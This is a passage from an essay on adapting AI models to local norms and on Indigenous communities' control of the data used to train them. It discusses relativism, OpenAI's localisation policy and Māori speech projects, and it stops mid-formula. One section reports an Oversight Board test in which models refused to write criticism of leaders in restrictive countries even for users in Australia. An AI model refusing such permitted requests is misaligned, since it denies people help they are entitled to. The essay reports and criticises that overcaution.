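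Poor pay limits who can take part, although pay doesn't give contributors influence. Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour, far more than PRISM. But the rate depended on education and country, so two people could earn very different amounts for the same judgement. The Kenyan speech project recommends that future releases state how developers credit and pay contributors, who decides on spelling and how disagreements are settled. Contributors may also want rights over the data they supply, which hourly pay doesn't give them.

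Local contributors will disagree, and the usual solution is a majority vote, which throws information away. Ali and colleagues combined the same toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on the results.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in the model's toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Took one person's rating | −0.146 |
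| Kept only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of only the majority's made more than twice as much difference as choosing women over men as raters. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though, like majority voting, it reduces each answer to one number. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting a minority's objections affect the result.

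Majority voting also discards how close the vote was. Suppose 70 of 100 Persian speakers prefer reply a to reply b. If a developer trains on all 100 choices with direct preference optimisation, the loss is lowest when the σ term in the formula from the first section equals 0.7, which preserves the split. If the developer records only that the majority chose a, the loss keeps falling as that term rises towards 1.

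Beltoft and colleagues suggest recording disagreement in the text of written principles. Most principles would be "settled". A "contested" one would include a minority version with equal standing, provided the dispute persists after discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and divides groups rather than individuals. The same committee would write both versions so that the minority's is not badly drafted. An "underdetermined" principle would leave the matter open until the model is in use, for example where two countries' laws conflict. For a contested principle, a developer could have the model present both views, let deployers choose one for each deployment, or pass the question to a person.

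## When a model should follow a local norm, and who decides

Whether a model should follow a local norm depends partly on the kind of norm, and writing a disagreement into the model's principles doesn't settle the question. People use "local norm" for greetings, laws, moral convictions and beliefs about the world, and giving everyone the same answer does harm in only some of these cases.

| What varies | Example | What a uniform answer loses | Who should settle it |
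|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Whether to decline the boss's coffee at first | It is wrong wherever the custom differs | People who live by the convention |
| Law | The age for buying alcohol | It is false in some countries | Legislators and courts, for what the law is |
| Contested value | Whether euthanasia should be legal | The views of everyone on the other side | The user |
| Claim of fact | Whether a vaccine causes infertility | Nothing | Whoever has the best evidence, wherever they live |

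The easiest norms to decide on are conventions, which a model should follow because they work only when people share them. An Iranian who observes taarof, a code of ritual politeness, isn't contradicting a Dane who doesn't. Claims of fact are nearly as easy, because their truth doesn't depend on where the user is. A model can report the fact that many people in a region distrust a vaccine, but it shouldn't tell them that their fear is correct. The user's location only affects which facts are useful, as with emergency numbers. It is true everywhere that people in Greece dial 112, but it is mainly useful to someone in Greece.

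Law is harder because a model can enforce a law as well as describe it. A model gives accurate information when it tells a user in Bangkok that Thailand punishes insults to its king, but it applies Thai law in Australia if it refuses to write criticism of the king for a user in Sydney.

Many requests combine facts, conventions and contested values. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, includes a question about the jirga, a council of elders that resolves disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. How a jirga works is a matter of fact and convention, but whether its rulings should stand when they conflict with human rights standards is a question of contested values. OpenAI's example of a good answer explains why people trust jirgas and what critics object to. OpenAI classes it as a violation to reply that modern courts should probably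 replace them.

### Why "norms differ" does not mean "follow the norm"

Philosophers distinguish three claims that are often grouped together as relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last substantively revised in June 2026) defines the first two.

- Descriptive relativism: societies disagree deeply and widely about morality.
- Metaethical relativism: moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group.
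- Normative relativism: it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality, as Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, puts it.

Value surveys can support only descriptive claims about what people value. The claim that a model should follow the local norm is much closer to a normative one, and arguing from the first to the second takes two steps.

Rachels (1999), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, argues that moral disagreement between cultures doesn't show that moral truth is relative. He retells a story from Herodotus about the Greeks, who burned their dead fathers, and the Callatians, who ate theirs. Each group found the other's practice horrifying. Their disagreement doesn't show that neither practice is objectively right, because one group could be mistaken. Similarly, some societies have believed that the earth is flat, but nobody concludes from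 this that the earth has no shape.

This shows that disagreement alone doesn't prove relativism, though Rachels grants that relativism could still be true. Relativists can reply that evidence can settle a dispute about the earth's shape, whereas reason can't always settle fundamental moral disputes. Most arguments for relativism add this premise, so their strength depends largely on how many disputes are fundamental. Rachels thinks there are fewer than there seem to be. People who refuse to eat cows because a cow might be somebody's reincarnated grandmother agree with their neighbours that eating a grandmother is wrong. They disagree only about whether the cow could be one. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, gives the relativist's answer that such explanations fail for other disputes, such as whether one may sacrifice an innocent person to save a hundred.

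The inference from the relativity of moral truth to tolerance is even weaker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers reject it. If every moral judgement is true only relative to a group's code, so is the judgement that groups should tolerate each other. A society whose code required it to correct its neighbours would be right, by its own standard, to do so.

Relativists also disagree about whose standards count. In the more common version, people judge conduct by their own group's standards, so a Californian company could consistently accept relativism and train its model on Californian norms. In the other version, people judge conduct by the standards of the person being judged. That would give the company a reason to adapt its model, but it would have to know which group a user belongs to, and a woman who grew up in Tehran and works in Toronto may belong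 to several.

### Universal rights, relativism and pluralism

Some people treat universal rights as a minimum and let local norms govern only what lies above it. Their best argument is against cultural relativism, which sets no such minimum. As Rachels points out, a consistent relativist can't condemn a society for taking slaves or setting out to destroy its Jews. Under relativism, a reformer such as Martin Luther King could ask his society to live up to its ideals, but could never say that the ideals were wrong.

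Rachels also argues that part of the floor is already universal. A society that let its infants die would disappear, one with no presumption of honesty couldn't communicate, and one that allowed murder at will would collapse. But this argument supports only a minimal floor, because a society can care for its own children and forbid killing among its own members while enslaving outsiders, and many have survived for centuries without free speech.

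International law sets a more substantial minimum standard. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to advise it on difficult moderation decisions, applies this standard to language models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board relies on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek, receive and impart information, and on the United Nations' principles for business. Under those principles, a company facing conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour human rights.

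In 1947, while the United Nations was debating human rights, the American Anthropological Association objected that nobody could show one culture's values to be better than another's. Anthropologists have never all agreed with that statement, and some now campaign for human rights. A more practical limit of human rights is that they leave most daily questions open, such as whether to accept an offer of coffee.

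Relativism has better arguments than the one from disagreement. The philosopher Gilbert Harman holds that telling people what they ought to do implies they have a motive to do it, and that such motives usually come from an implicit agreement with others. Advice that appeals to an agreement people never joined gives them no reason to act. David Velleman argues that communities don't even share the same set of possible actions. In taarof, for example, the driver's offer of a free ride is neither a gift nor a lie, and a foreigner who calls it insincere is judging an action the driver didn't perform. A model trained on these views would at least try to understand what people are doing before judging them. But many philosophers reject Harman's premise, because a duty may bind people who have no wish to fulfil it.

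Pluralism, as a moral view, holds that there are several genuine values, that they conflict, and that societies can reasonably rank them differently. One society may give more weight to loyalty to parents and another to independence, without either making a mistake. A pluralist can still say that slavery lies outside the reasonable range, which makes this one of the positions that mix relativism with objectivism. (The pluralistic alignment of the previous section is a set of design aims, and a developer could adopt those with any moral view.)

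Pluralism fits ordinary judgement well, since most people neither rank all family customs nor excuse every one of them. Its weakness is that someone must decide where the reasonable range ends, and people tend to place their own customs well inside it. It is still the most workable of the three for a general-purpose assistant, because it lets the model take local values seriously without treating them as beyond criticism.

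### Who speaks for a culture

All three positions refer to what a culture values, but people within a culture disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* lists neglect of this diversity among the standard objections to relativism. Language models make the problem worse because tuning tends to leave them with one answer per country, often the majority's. Many Nigerians may defer to their elders, but a model that assumes this of a particular Nigerian user is stereotyping.

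A model told to ignore culture would still apply its default norms, which are often American. It helps to distinguish between using a norm to predict how other people will react and using it to guess what the user believes. If a user asks how her grandmother will take a blunt refusal, the model has to generalise about grandmothers, but the user can correct it. The model doesn't need to guess the user's own beliefs, because it can ask her.

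Dissenters face a more serious risk. In Rachels's example, a South African in 1975 who wondered whether apartheid was right would only have had to consult his society's code. But most South Africans were Black and had no vote, so that code was in practice the code of the people in power. A model that followed it would have favored the government over the majority of the population. Where dissenters are a minority, as with lower castes in many Indian towns, even a fair survey would favor the majority's view over theirs.

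Mukherjee and Mathew want companies to replace the "etic" (outsider's) view of a culture with the "emic" view, which is how its members experience it. They argue that communities should set their own limits on harmful speech because nobody lets outsiders do this offline. But members of the same culture can experience it differently. A Kannada speaker from a dominant caste may consider an old saying harmless, while a Dalit colleague (from the castes once called "untouchable") finds it insulting.

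However, a policy team in California knows even less about the saying, so keeping the decision there protects nobody. This is a reason to choose contributors carefully rather than trust whoever claims to represent the community. A developer can deliberately recruit from low-status groups, publish who wrote the rules, and make sure the model explains the dissenting view to anyone who asks.

### Censorship presented as culture

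Governments have the strongest motive to speak for a culture, and they can easily describe a ban on criticising the ruler as respect. The Oversight Board tested whether such bans show up in models' answers. It asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. According to Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want*, the test covered five places that restrict speech (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that mostly permit it (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

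The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive group and 14 per cent of requests about the permissive one. The Board sent every request from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's law on insulting the monarchy. In other refusals, models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles.

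When the Board asked for opinions instead, the models refused about equally often for both groups. Those that answered were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, often because of the danger. This suggests a less sinister reason for some of the refusals, which is that a flyer can get its author arrested in Cambodia. But a warning would have dealt with that danger, and refusing also denies help to an exile in Melbourne.

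The test used few prompts and ten jurisdictions, and the Board says it can't determine the cause. The pattern could come from training data from a censored press, without any official asking for it, or from general caution or deliberate restrictions. Outsiders have little chance of finding out which. Asare-Kyei (2026), a Board member, reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that the Board filed freedom of information requests in five countries about official pressure on AI companies, and that all five were declined.

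When a government says a speech restriction reflects its people's culture, a prison penalty is evidence that some of them disagree, because a state has little reason to punish speech that nobody wants to say. Thailand, for example, imprisons people for insulting the king. Many Thais sincerely revere him, and a model should explain this accurately. It can also choose its words with care when answering someone who shares that reverence, without refusing requests from people who don't.

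Mukherjee and Mathew raise a further danger, a "splinternet" in which each population has its own AI system and its own version of reality. They hope a common technical protocol would let systems with different values communicate. They don't describe the protocol, and a government that wanted to isolate its citizens would have no reason to adopt it.

### OpenAI's rule for local versions

OpenAI published a rule for such cases on 6 February 2026, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. Governments had told the company they wanted sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state builds, hosts or adapts to keep control over it. OpenAI was already testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum.

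In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localisation may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires the model to omit something, each affected response must indicate what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. The model must also identify anything it adds.

Suppose a country's law forbids any mention of a massacre by its army. ChatGPT could discuss the event in the local dialect and in a formal register, but it could not call the massacre a riot. If the law required silence about the deaths, the reply would have to include a notice that casualty information was omitted for legal reasons. Readers would then at least know there was something to look up elsewhere.

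For contested values, the *Model Spec* tells the model to present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. It makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, which the model should clearly call wrong. In practice this is pluralism limited by fundamental rights. The rule follows the sorting at the start of this section quite closely, but it has some large gaps.

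The *Model Spec* protects its main rules from localisation "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government that wants a model to omit information can therefore pass a law requiring it, and the user is then only told that something has been left out. This notice helps, because silent censorship is much harder to detect, but the user still doesn't get the information.

Under OpenAI's rule on balance, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance of same-sex marriage is very different in the Netherlands and Nigeria. If the balance can't change with the country, OpenAI has to mean acceptance in the world as a whole or in some particular part of it, and the rule doesn't specify which.

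**The rule on facts covers only some products.** OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models and organisations that run their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer rules, but doesn't require them to. In every deployment, including those for governments, OpenAI forbids using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes.

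OpenAI's staff decide the rules. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. The company also collects public comments, many of which have led to changes. It says that if its models followed only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason to leave most contested questions to users, but OpenAI still makes a moral judgment when it decides which questions are contested and which involve rights violations.

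### The reported version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported that the company was preparing a special ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI's partner was G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. Some of the report's claims are much better sourced than others.

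| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The Emirates were the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments | OpenAI's own announcement |
| The special version is for the Emirati government's use | OpenAI officials, to Semafor |
| It will be fluent in the local Arabic and may restrict some content | Semafor's reporting, with details still undecided |
| The Emirates hope it will take a political line consistent with the monarchy's | One unnamed person who worked on the project |

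The first row comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which describes the programme as "rooted in democratic values". That description is odd because the partnership is with a monarchy that has no elected government. The last row contains the most serious claim and the least certain, since it describes what one side hopes for, and OpenAI may have refused.

Ordinary residents would keep the global ChatGPT. Albergotti reports that OpenAI plans to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits content and to tell users when it does so, which matches the published policy. In his hypothetical example, a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might receive a notice that the request broke the law. Since asking about gay rights isn't the same as promoting LGBTQ+ content, a cautious company could censor more than the law requires.

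If the special version is only for government use, OpenAI's rule on the substance and balance of facts probably wouldn't bind it, because that rule covers products the company offers directly to consumers. A chatbot that helps civil servants draft letters in the government's preferred terms would do little harm, but if it answered questions about a jailed critic on a ministry's public website, it could breach the ban on manipulation, which applies everywhere. The published rules don't specify who would check for such breaches.

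Later news neither confirms nor refutes the report. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed several agreements with OpenAI after its crown prince met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) lists four, on government services, energy, investment and education, and doesn't mention a local ChatGPT. In Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026), a senior official says the partnership began early in the year. That fits the date of Semafor's story but isn't evidence about a political line.

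### Advice on a marriage the parents oppose

Suppose a 27-year-old woman in Jaipur tells a model that her parents reject the man she wants to marry. He belongs to another caste, and an astrologer has told her parents that the couple's horoscopes clash. She asks what she should do.

Parts of the answer don't depend on any moral theory. Indian law lets adults marry across castes without their parents' consent. Horoscopes don't predict whether a marriage will be happy. The model can tell her so without mocking her parents, much as the *Model Spec* lets it explain that a practice has no factual support but not condemn the practice wholesale. She can follow convention in how she raises the subject, perhaps by asking an aunt to speak to her father first. The remaining question, how much her parents' wishes should count, is a contested matter of values.

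A universalist would start from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which requires the free and full consent of both spouses. The model would tell her that the choice is hers, that caste gives nobody the right to stop her, and where to find help if her family threatens her. It wouldn't tell her to marry him, because she is also free to put her parents first.

Suppose a woman's parents object to her marriage because of the man's caste. A relativist has to choose which group's standards to apply before advising her. By the standards of her parents' community, she may owe them obedience, or at least need their blessing before she marries. Her friends and colleagues may live by a code that supports the opposite choice. A normative relativist also couldn't call the caste objection wrong. Relativism does better if the parents object only because the couple plan to emigrate and leave them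 alone in old age. That plan violates nobody's rights, so the answer depends mostly on the duties her community recognises.

On a pluralist view, her freedom and her loyalty to her parents both matter, and the model should help her weigh them. It would ask how much she depends on her family and whether their opposition might soften. It could describe what other couples have done, such as waiting, finding a relative to mediate, or marrying first and trying to reconcile later. It would give caste prejudice less weight than a parent's fear of losing a daughter, and it would stop weighing the two sides if she mentioned violence.

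In OpenAI's example of romantic advice, a user wonders whether to leave a boyfriend, and the approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". This is neutral about whether to leave, but it assumes that the decision belongs to one person. If the user is a woman in Jaipur whose family treats marriage as a joint decision, the reply favors her authority over her parents'. A model could instead ask how her family usually makes such decisions and whether she wants to make this one the same way. If she says she has already decided and only needs help with a letter to her father, the model should help her write it, with the forms of address that a daughter in Jaipur would use.

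## What communities claim over data that trains a model, and how they can enforce it

A model can write the Jaipur woman's letter because it learned from letters that a great many people wrote to their fathers, and nobody could say whose. In a small language, people can often tell whose words a model learned from. A few hundred hours of radio interviews may be much of the recorded speech that a developer can find, and listeners know the speakers by name.

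Communities in this position claim the authority to decide whether anyone may collect their recordings, texts and knowledge, how people may use them, and who benefits. Because the authority belongs to the group, no single member can sign it away.

Suppose an elder told a fishing story on tribal radio in 1985. She learned it from her grandfather, and it names reefs that her relatives still fish. A company now wants to train a speech model on the broadcast. The elder's consent isn't enough, because she agreed only to a broadcast and could speak only for herself. Privacy law offers the community little protection, because the company could remove her name and still use the story. Whoever made the recording usually owns its copyright. The story itself is probably too old for copyright, and nobody can copyright a language.

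Individual rights also don't cover harms to groups. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, points out that large technology companies can infer things about whole groups and target them. Even if every member had good control over their own records, a company could still learn a lot about the group from the members who agreed to share theirs.

### OCAP, CARE and Article 31

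Two sets of principles, OCAP and CARE, turn the claim into working rules. First Nations in Canada began developing OCAP for health research in the late 1990s, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre now maintains it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published CARE in 2019 to complement FAIR, a set of principles scientists use to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share but doesn't address who benefits.

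| Principle | What it requires | Applied to the fishing story |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (OCAP) | A community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information | The station may own the tape, but the community owns the knowledge on it |
| Control (OCAP) | The community may direct every stage, from collection to disposal | It can allow transcription and refuse model training |
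| Access (OCAP) | Members can reach information about themselves, wherever it is | The elder's grandchildren can hear the tape |
| Possession (OCAP) | The community physically holds the data | The tape and its digital copy sit on the community's own machines |
| Collective benefit (CARE) | Indigenous peoples gain from the use of the data | The speech model works for them, at a price they can pay |
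| Authority to control (CARE) | Others recognise their rights and let them govern the data | The company asks the community's governing body as well as the station |
| Responsibility (CARE) | Users of the data show how they support the people it came from | The company helps to train local transcribers |
| Ethics (CARE) | The people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage | Nobody publishes the location of the reefs |

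Possession is the only one of the eight principles that a community can secure without anyone else's cooperation. A station, a company or a court has to act on the others. CARE has no equivalent of possession.

Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, gives communities' claim over their data its broadest legal wording. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) quotes the first paragraph, which says Indigenous peoples have the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. The article covers oral traditions and literatures, and adds a right to intellectual property over them. The second paragraph requires states to take effective measures, together with Indigenous peoples, to recognise and protect these rights. Neither paragraph mentions data or places a duty on companies, so a community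 that wants to use Article 31 against a developer generally has to go through a government.

### Te Hiku Media and the outside models

Te Hiku Media is a radio station and technology developer in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs to five iwi and has broadcast since 1990. For one programme, its staff interviewed elders who were native speakers of Māori, mainly so that others could hear how they spoke. The station kept the tapes, along with recordings of community meetings. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the digitised archive includes about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some of them born in the late nineteenth century.

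Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so Te Hiku built a speech recogniser. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024), the team explains that data sovereignty obliged it to use only data collected with proper permission. Volunteers supplied nearly 400 hours of labelled speech for the first model. A later model handles both Māori and New Zealand English, including speakers who switch between the two. It has 120 million parameters, compared with 1,550 million in the largest versions of OpenAI's Whisper. The article that Telkom University reposted puts the Te Hiku recogniser's accuracy at 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for bilingual speech.

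The team also wanted its own test. Control over the test is part of the community's claim, because the test determines which Māori counts as correct. FLEURS, a Google speech dataset that covers 102 languages, uses sentences translated from English Wikipedia. When Duncan and colleagues marked the Māori part as they would a student's work, they found only four mentions of Māori people, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. The translator had described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy. The recordings seemed to have four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly. Te Hiku's test gives the most weight to four native speakers born before 1930, because the community wants learners to hear that sound.

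In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper. The company had trained it on audio collected online, and 1,381 of the 680,000 hours were in Māori. That is 0.2 per cent of the total but over three times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Members of Te Hiku's Papa Reo project responded with the essay *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni et al., 2023). Willison (2023) quotes its main questions: where the developers got Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result.

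OpenAI didn't respond when Context asked for comment for *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* (2023). The public facts show that OpenAI used Māori speech and hasn't listed its sources, but not that any of the speech came from Te Hiku's archive. Some speakers may also have been happy for anyone to use their videos. But the objection doesn't depend on whether OpenAI took data from that archive. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that the communities the data came from should decide whether anyone uses it and for what.

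### The Waikato voice

A community may need little data to build a synthetic voice if it chooses the data well. Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng built one at the University of Waikato from 7 hours and 45 minutes of cleaned recordings, whereas developers usually recommend hundreds of hours. Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language mentor, first read aloud from books, which gave 4.5 hours of audio. She then recorded a list of sentences and words, including very rare ones, that Keegan's brother Peter, a linguist, had compiled.

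The model did far better when Eng converted the text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, than when he gave it plain letters. Māori needs this conversion because vowel length changes meaning. *Keke* is a cake, *kēkē* is an armpit, and *kekē* means to creak. Eng trained three open-source systems and kept Piper, which runs offline on a local machine.

The standard measure of whether synthetic speech is intelligible is

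word error rate = (words replaced + words missed + words added) / words in the original text

The synthetic voice had 6.78 errors per hundred words. Sixty-eight fluent speakers, including some members of Katipa's family, then tried to tell it from her real voice. They were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Ownership of the voice was still unsettled in May 2026, although people often describe it as Māori-owned. Under ordinary intellectual property law it belongs to Katipa. Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, and that Katipa's role is to protect it for her grandchildren. Keegan had not released the voice publicly and was discussing guardianship with the three iwi to which Katipa belongs. Google had paid for part of the work without setting conditions or taking a share of ownership, and a Wellington company had donated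 hosting and computing power for a year. The iwi will therefore need their own money or machines to keep the voice running.

### When fluency is a sign of lost control

In *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, Te Taka Keegan argues that when an outside company's model becomes proficient in Māori, it may look like inclusion but "signals a critical loss of sovereignty" over the language. This is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind most of the tests in earlier sections, that a better score in a language is good for its speakers.

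The argument has two parts. First, a model can't become fluent in Māori without a great deal of Māori text and speech, so its fluency is evidence that this material has left Māori control. Second, the model produces Māori without Māori oversight, which displaces the people who used to have authority over the language. For instance, a learner asks a chatbot instead of an elder whether a sentence is correct.

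The inference in the first part is reasonable but not certain, because some Māori text is public by design, such as parliamentary debates, and the Waikato team itself used Wikipedia articles, government documents and theses from open repositories. The second part is a prediction about people's behaviour, and the report doesn't test it. Keegan wants iwi to have fluent models of their own, but he worries about fluent models that aren't accountable to anyone in the community.

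The report's experiments show why he finds this urgent. The team tried to build Māori chatbots from open models on consumer graphics cards at the university, to keep all data on campus. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned mostly on machine-translated examples wrote that the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840, was an agreement between the governments of India and Asia. Another model translated questions into English instead of answering them. Giving models a Māori document to consult worked a little better, and Mistral's NeMo gave reasonable answers about one article.

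Whisper, however, transcribed Māori so well that the team saw no need to fine-tune it. It was the best Māori tool in the report, though Te Hiku's staff had called it a case of colonisation. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and a local team could do better with today's open models.

### Refusal and custody

The simplest way for a community to control its data is to withhold it. According to the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, an American translation company once asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings, and Te Hiku's leaders regarded the request as "indigenous data theft". Jones told Context that Te Hiku had also turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

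Refusing to share data works only while the community has the sole copy. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* notes that anyone who uploads material to Google's services gives Google the right to create derivative works from it, which may include training models. Te Hiku therefore built its own platform, Whare Kōrero, where about 20 Māori radio stations now publish. Each station decides what to put there and who may use it.

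Some groups go further by seeking physical control of their data. The Māori company Āhau makes free software in which families record their genealogy. Kukutai explains that the software encrypts the records on the family's own devices and that the company keeps no copy. No one could therefore get the records from Āhau through a court order or a burglary. The technologist Amber Craig says people at Papawai Marae are considering how to bring back data that others have taken about their land and water, and host it on their own land (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

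Custody reliably protects material that has never left the community. It protects broadcasts much less, because a scraper can record any programme that the public can play. If the fishing story went out on air in 1985 and a listener later posted a tape of it, locking the station's archive would not stop a scraper from copying that tape. Legal authority over a territory is limited in a similar way. Federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations, but the AI researcher Michael Running Wolf told Context that this power ends at the reservation's border.

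### Licences

A licence lets a community share data and attach conditions. Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence is named after the Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku describes itself as the recordings' guardian, not their owner, and promises to manage them under tikanga, or Māori custom. Any benefit must return to the people the data came from. Te Hiku rejects ordinary open-source terms, which let anyone use the material. It says most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology, so openness mainly helps those who already have them.

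The version of the licence for Te Hiku's speech software is more specific. Kukutai reports that it forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. Anyone who wants access must first sign a binding agreement to respect these limits. Taiuru, who has also criticised Te Hiku, later proposed five more licences based on this one.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, from researchers at the University of Pretoria, addresses the same imbalance by setting different terms depending on where the user is. People in Africa and other developing regions can use a dataset fairly freely without negotiating, while users in wealthy countries have to negotiate and give something back to the community that supplied it. The community would still need to check who was really using the data, since a company from a wealthy country might have an office in Africa.

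Licences work best against organisations that want to be seen to obey them. If a developer signs Te Hiku's agreement and then sells a surveillance tool built on Te Hiku's software, Te Hiku has a contract to enforce and knows whom to sue. If another developer scrapes the same speech from the web, there is no contract. Te Hiku would first have to show that the developer had used the speech, and then rely on copyright, which may not cover the material or may allow the use. Few radio stations could afford to bring that case in an American court.

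### Labels

Traditional Knowledge (TK) labels are digital tags that a community can attach to data somebody else holds, to show where the material came from and how the community expects users to treat it. The organisation Local Contexts maintains the labels. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have attached them to recordings of their ancestors from 1890, which the Library of Congress holds on wax cylinders.

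Communities can put biocultural labels on research data about plants, animals and genes, and three Māori tribes have added them to a national biodiversity database. One label means that the community has conditions for consent, and another means that it is open to commercial work. The labels can help a willing company find the right people to ask.

Kukutai says the TK labels are useful to institutions "wanting to do the right thing" but are not legally enforceable. The labels can also get lost when recordings are collected for model training. If a scraper saves only the audio from a web page, it leaves the label behind, and the engineer who later assembles the dataset never sees it.

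### Data commons and cooperatives

A data commons pools contributions so that many people can use them. Mozilla's Common Voice is the best-known example for speech. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and Mozilla has released the recordings with almost no restrictions. Small developers get the same material as large ones, but contributors give up control of their recordings when they donate them. If a speaker records an hour of speech to help local schools, any technology company can use it too. When the Waikato team checked, Common Voice had no recordings in Māori.

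Running Wolf suggests a cooperative owned by Indigenous communities, which could pay its members for their data and speed up research. Members could set terms together, and fifty communities would have more bargaining power than one radio station. But buyers won't pay for data they can get free. If a company has already scraped 1,381 hours of recordings, it will mainly pay for better ones, or for permission that protects its reputation.

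### Models that the community runs

A community that runs its own model doesn't have to trust another organisation with its recordings, and it decides what the model is for. Te Hiku's recogniser shows that a small team can do this well for speech. Keegan hopes that iwi such as Maniapoto and Tūhoe will eventually each have a language model trained on their own people's speech.

General language models are much more expensive. According to the Waikato report, Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 processors costing $25,000 to $30,000 each, or at least $400 million for the chips alone. A community will therefore usually adapt a company's open model. It can do this without handing over its recordings, but the model it starts from was trained on whatever the company scraped. If that model learned Māori from the web, the iwi's version depends partly on the scraping the iwi objects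 to.

Harley (2025) reports in *Teaching the machines to speak* that Jones has proposed a network of small, Indigenous-owned computing centres that run on renewable energy. These would cut the cost of cloud services and create skilled jobs. They wouldn't stop anyone else from training on Māori language data, because having its own model doesn't let a community control what others do.

### Parts that a developer can remove

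FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is designed to let a data owner contribute to a shared model and withdraw later (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, *FlexOlmo*, 2025). It is a mixture of experts, a model in which many layers have several parallel parts and a router chooses which of them process each token.

Normally a developer trains all the parts together on all the data. With FlexOlmo, every owner starts with a frozen copy of the same public model and trains one new expert beside it, on the owner's own machines and data, so that the expert learns to work with the public model. The owner sends the developer only the finished expert and a list of numbers that the router uses to match the expert with suitable text. The developer joins the experts without further training on anyone's private data. If an owner leaves, the developer deletes that owner's expert.

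An iwi could keep the tape of the fishing story, train an expert module on its whole archive, and offer that module to a national model. If the developer broke the agreement, the iwi could demand the module's removal, and the rest of the model would keep working.

Shi and colleagues built models with up to 37 billion parameters from a public part and experts on subjects such as news, code and mathematics. Adding the experts improved on the public model by a relative average of 41 per cent across 31 tests. Removing the news expert mainly hurt performance on news. The experiment shows convincingly that such parts can be separated, but none of the datasets was a small language's archive. An expert trained on only a few hundred hours of transcribed speech might add much less.

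Withdrawal also depends on the developer's honesty. Once a developer publishes an expert's parameters, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them after the withdrawal. The expert can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, though the team found this was rare. Deleting the expert also does not affect Māori text in the shared public part.

### Why control weakens after training

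Ordinary models have no such removable part. During training, a developer repeatedly makes the change

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss on the current examples

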